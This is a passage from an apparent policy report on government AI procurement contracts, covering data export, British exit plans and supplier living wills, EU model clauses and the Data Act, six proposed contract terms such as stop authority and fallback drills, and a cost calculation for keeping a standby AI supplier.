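An agency that suspects its supplier of tampering may not want to leave its data with that supplier for another 30 days. Regular exports during the contract solve most of this problem. If the benefits agency copies its records once a month and the contract ends suddenly, it could lose the records of about 18,000 applications. Copying them every night would limit the loss to 900 at most. The agency could then order deletion on the first day, once it has confirmed that the last copy works.

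A tuned model is harder to keep. The June draft gave the government ownership of customized models but did not require the supplier to hand over model weights, so the supplier might have to delete a model that the agency owns. The contract should at least list the tuning materials as items for export.

### British exit plans and European clauses

In the United Kingdom, a supplier of government services often has to write an exit plan soon after it starts. Under the standard exit schedules, it must also keep the plan current and maintain a register of the assets and agreements that a successor would need. The schedule long used for orders under the Crown Commercial Service's frameworks lets the buyer ask for up to 12 months of help after the contract ends, with an extension of up to six months. American contracts that include FAR 52.237-3 provide for up to 90 days.

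The British approach makes the supplier plan the handover while its engineers still remember how they built the connections. But a plan written in the third month may be badly out of date by the fourth year, and a supplier has little reason to make leaving look easy. The buyer therefore has to test the plan, and a buyer of AI should ask for a new one after each major model change.

Britain added planning for supplier insolvency after Carillion, a construction and services company, went into liquidation in January 2018 with about 420 public contracts. Its staff served school meals and cleaned hospitals, so the government paid to keep the work going while it found new suppliers. The National Audit Office estimated that year that the collapse would cost taxpayers £148 million. Suppliers of critical services must now provide resolution planning information, sometimes called a living will. It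 describes the company's structure and contracts so that the government and an insolvency administrator can keep essential services running. The model contracts also require a supplier to report signs of financial distress, such as a falling credit rating, and to explain how it will protect the service.

For an AI supplier, a living will would have to name the company that hosts the model, the monthly computing bill and the few employees who can restart the system. It would also say whether an administrator may legally keep the model running for one customer. After Carillion collapsed, its cleaners could keep working if someone paid them. A hosted model also needs its servers and license, and the cloud company may already have closed the account. The government could reserve the right to pay the cloud company directly. This would keep the model running for only a few weeks, but the agency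 may be able to export its data in that time.

The European Union's model clauses for public purchases of AI focus on how a system behaves. A group of public buyers and experts, working with the European Commission, published a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers attach them to a main contract that must cover payment, liability and intellectual property. An American drafter will find good language in them for stopping a system immediately, but much less for managing a long handover.

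The EU's Data Act, which has applied to cloud services since September 2025, fills some of that gap. It lets customers switch providers on no more than two months' notice. As adopted, it normally gives them a transition of up to 30 days, which the provider can extend to seven months if 30 days is technically unworkable. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. This order resolves the conflict between deletion and handover. The Act probably covers hosted models, although it was not written with fine-tuned models in mind.

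### Six terms and the arguments over them

The following terms would let the benefits agency stop a model at once and still have an orderly handover. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Stop authority | The program manager may halt any AI function by email. The supplier blocks it within one hour, preserves all data and charges 20% of the normal price until use resumes. |
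| Wind-down length | On request, the supplier continues the listed functions for up to 24 weeks, in four-week steps, at the listed price. |
| Priced transition work | The supplier provides up to 90 engineer-days at $1,600 a day, before or after the contract ends. |
| Standby supplier | A second company keeps an authorized, connected model ready to take over within one working day. |
| Fallback drills | Twice a year, the agency performs the function without the main model for three working days. |
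| End date for exemptions | Permission to keep using a stopped function names that function and ends after 60 days. |

Naming a stop authority saves the hours staff would otherwise spend finding someone who can act. The contract already fixes the price of a halt, so the manager can order one without making an unauthorized commitment. However, a nervous manager may stop a useful model over a single bad answer, and the supplier must keep its servers ready while it earns a fifth of its fee, so bidders will charge something for that risk. The agency can limit the risk by requiring a second official to confirm any halt longer than five days. The same term can require a named official to answer within four hours when the supplier asks for a halt. The Business Software Alliance complained that the word "irrevocable" in GSA's license might keep suppliers from suspending service even when a customer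 misuses it.

A 24-week wind-down allows four weeks more than the 20 that a move is likely to take. A longer period would be more comfortable, but it would let officials postpone the difficult work. Dividing the wind-down into four-week steps, like the one-month extensions suggested earlier, makes the agency keep reviewing whether it still needs the old model. The supplier cannot easily promise the servers to anyone else while the end date is uncertain, so it could reasonably ask for four weeks' notice before the last step. The wind-down should cover only functions that are safe to continue, so that nobody can use it to restart a function that the manager has halted.

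Agreeing on a price for transition work in advance is cheaper if the agency knows roughly what it will need. The 36 connections in the earlier example required 90 engineer-days of work, which would cost $144,000 at $1,600 a day. The agency could include that sum when comparing bids. The estimate may be much too low, because the number of connections usually grows. A fixed price for the whole job would shift that risk to the supplier, which would then raise its bid or do the minimum. A daily rate with a maximum number of days is a sensible compromise, and the agency pays nothing if it never leaves.

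Drills are the only one of the six terms that tests whether the others work. If everyone at the benefits agency took part in a three-day drill, examiners would fall 600 applications behind each day, and 1,800 people would wait longer for an answer. Running the drill in one office that handles a tenth of the cases would reduce that to about 180. It would still reveal problems such as an expired login or new examiners who have never read a complete file. If the agency has a standby supplier, some of the drills should use it.

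An exemption without an end date gradually becomes a decision to keep the system, and NSPM-11's renewable exceptions could have the same effect. But a firm date may arrive before the replacement is ready, and an official might then have to choose between breaking the rule and leaving people without benefits. The contract can avoid this by allowing a renewal if a more senior official signs it and the agency reports the result of its latest drill. These conditions serve the purpose of the date by making each renewal more difficult than the last.

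### When a standby supplier pays for itself

The standby supplier costs far more than the other terms, and the agency pays for it every year, even in years when it doesn't need one. Without a standby, for example, an agency might need 20 weeks to bring in another model after a sudden stop, while its backlog grew by 3,000 applications a week, to 60,000. If each delayed application cost $250 in overtime, repeated inquiries and emergency payments, the backlog would cost $15 million, and an urgent contract would add $1 million. A standby that works would prevent this $16 million loss for $2 million a year.

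The standby is worth buying when the yearly chance of a sudden stop, multiplied by the loss, exceeds its cost:

Break-even chance = $2 million ÷ $16 million = 12.5%

At a 20% chance of a stop each year, the agency would avoid an average loss of $3.2 million a year, which is $1.2 million more than it spends. At 5%, it would avoid $800,000 a year, which is $1.2 million less than it spends. The break-even chance of 12.5% a year amounts to roughly a 49% chance of at least one stop in five years.

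The standby will not always work, because both models may run on the same cloud service or one order may bar both companies. If the standby is available in three out of four stops, it prevents an average loss of $12 million per stop, and the break-even chance rises to 16.7%. If it is available in half of them, the break-even chance is 25%. A second supplier with a different cloud host and integrator may therefore be worth more than the second-best model.

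The price of the standby matters just as much. If the benefits agency paid $600,000 a year, as the intelligence center did to keep its second model ready, it would break even at a chance of 3.75%. It could also send the second supplier 5% of its ordinary cases. Part of the standby fee would then buy work the agency needs anyway, and the agency would see every week that the connection still works.

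Nobody has good data on how often agencies suddenly lose a model. The Pentagon barred one of its four AI suppliers about eight months after making the awards. One in four would be well above the break-even chance, but a single dispute is too little evidence for an estimate, and a benefits office may face quite different risks. The agency can instead judge whether the chance is below one in eight. That judgment should cover every cause, including safety failures, exclusion orders, retirement of the model and insolvency.

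The calculation probably understates the value of a standby, because it assumes that sudden stops are imposed on the agency, when some are the agency's own choice. A manager who knows that a second model can take over by the next morning is more likely to switch off one that denies people benefits they are owed, and the $16 million does not include the harm from leaving it on.
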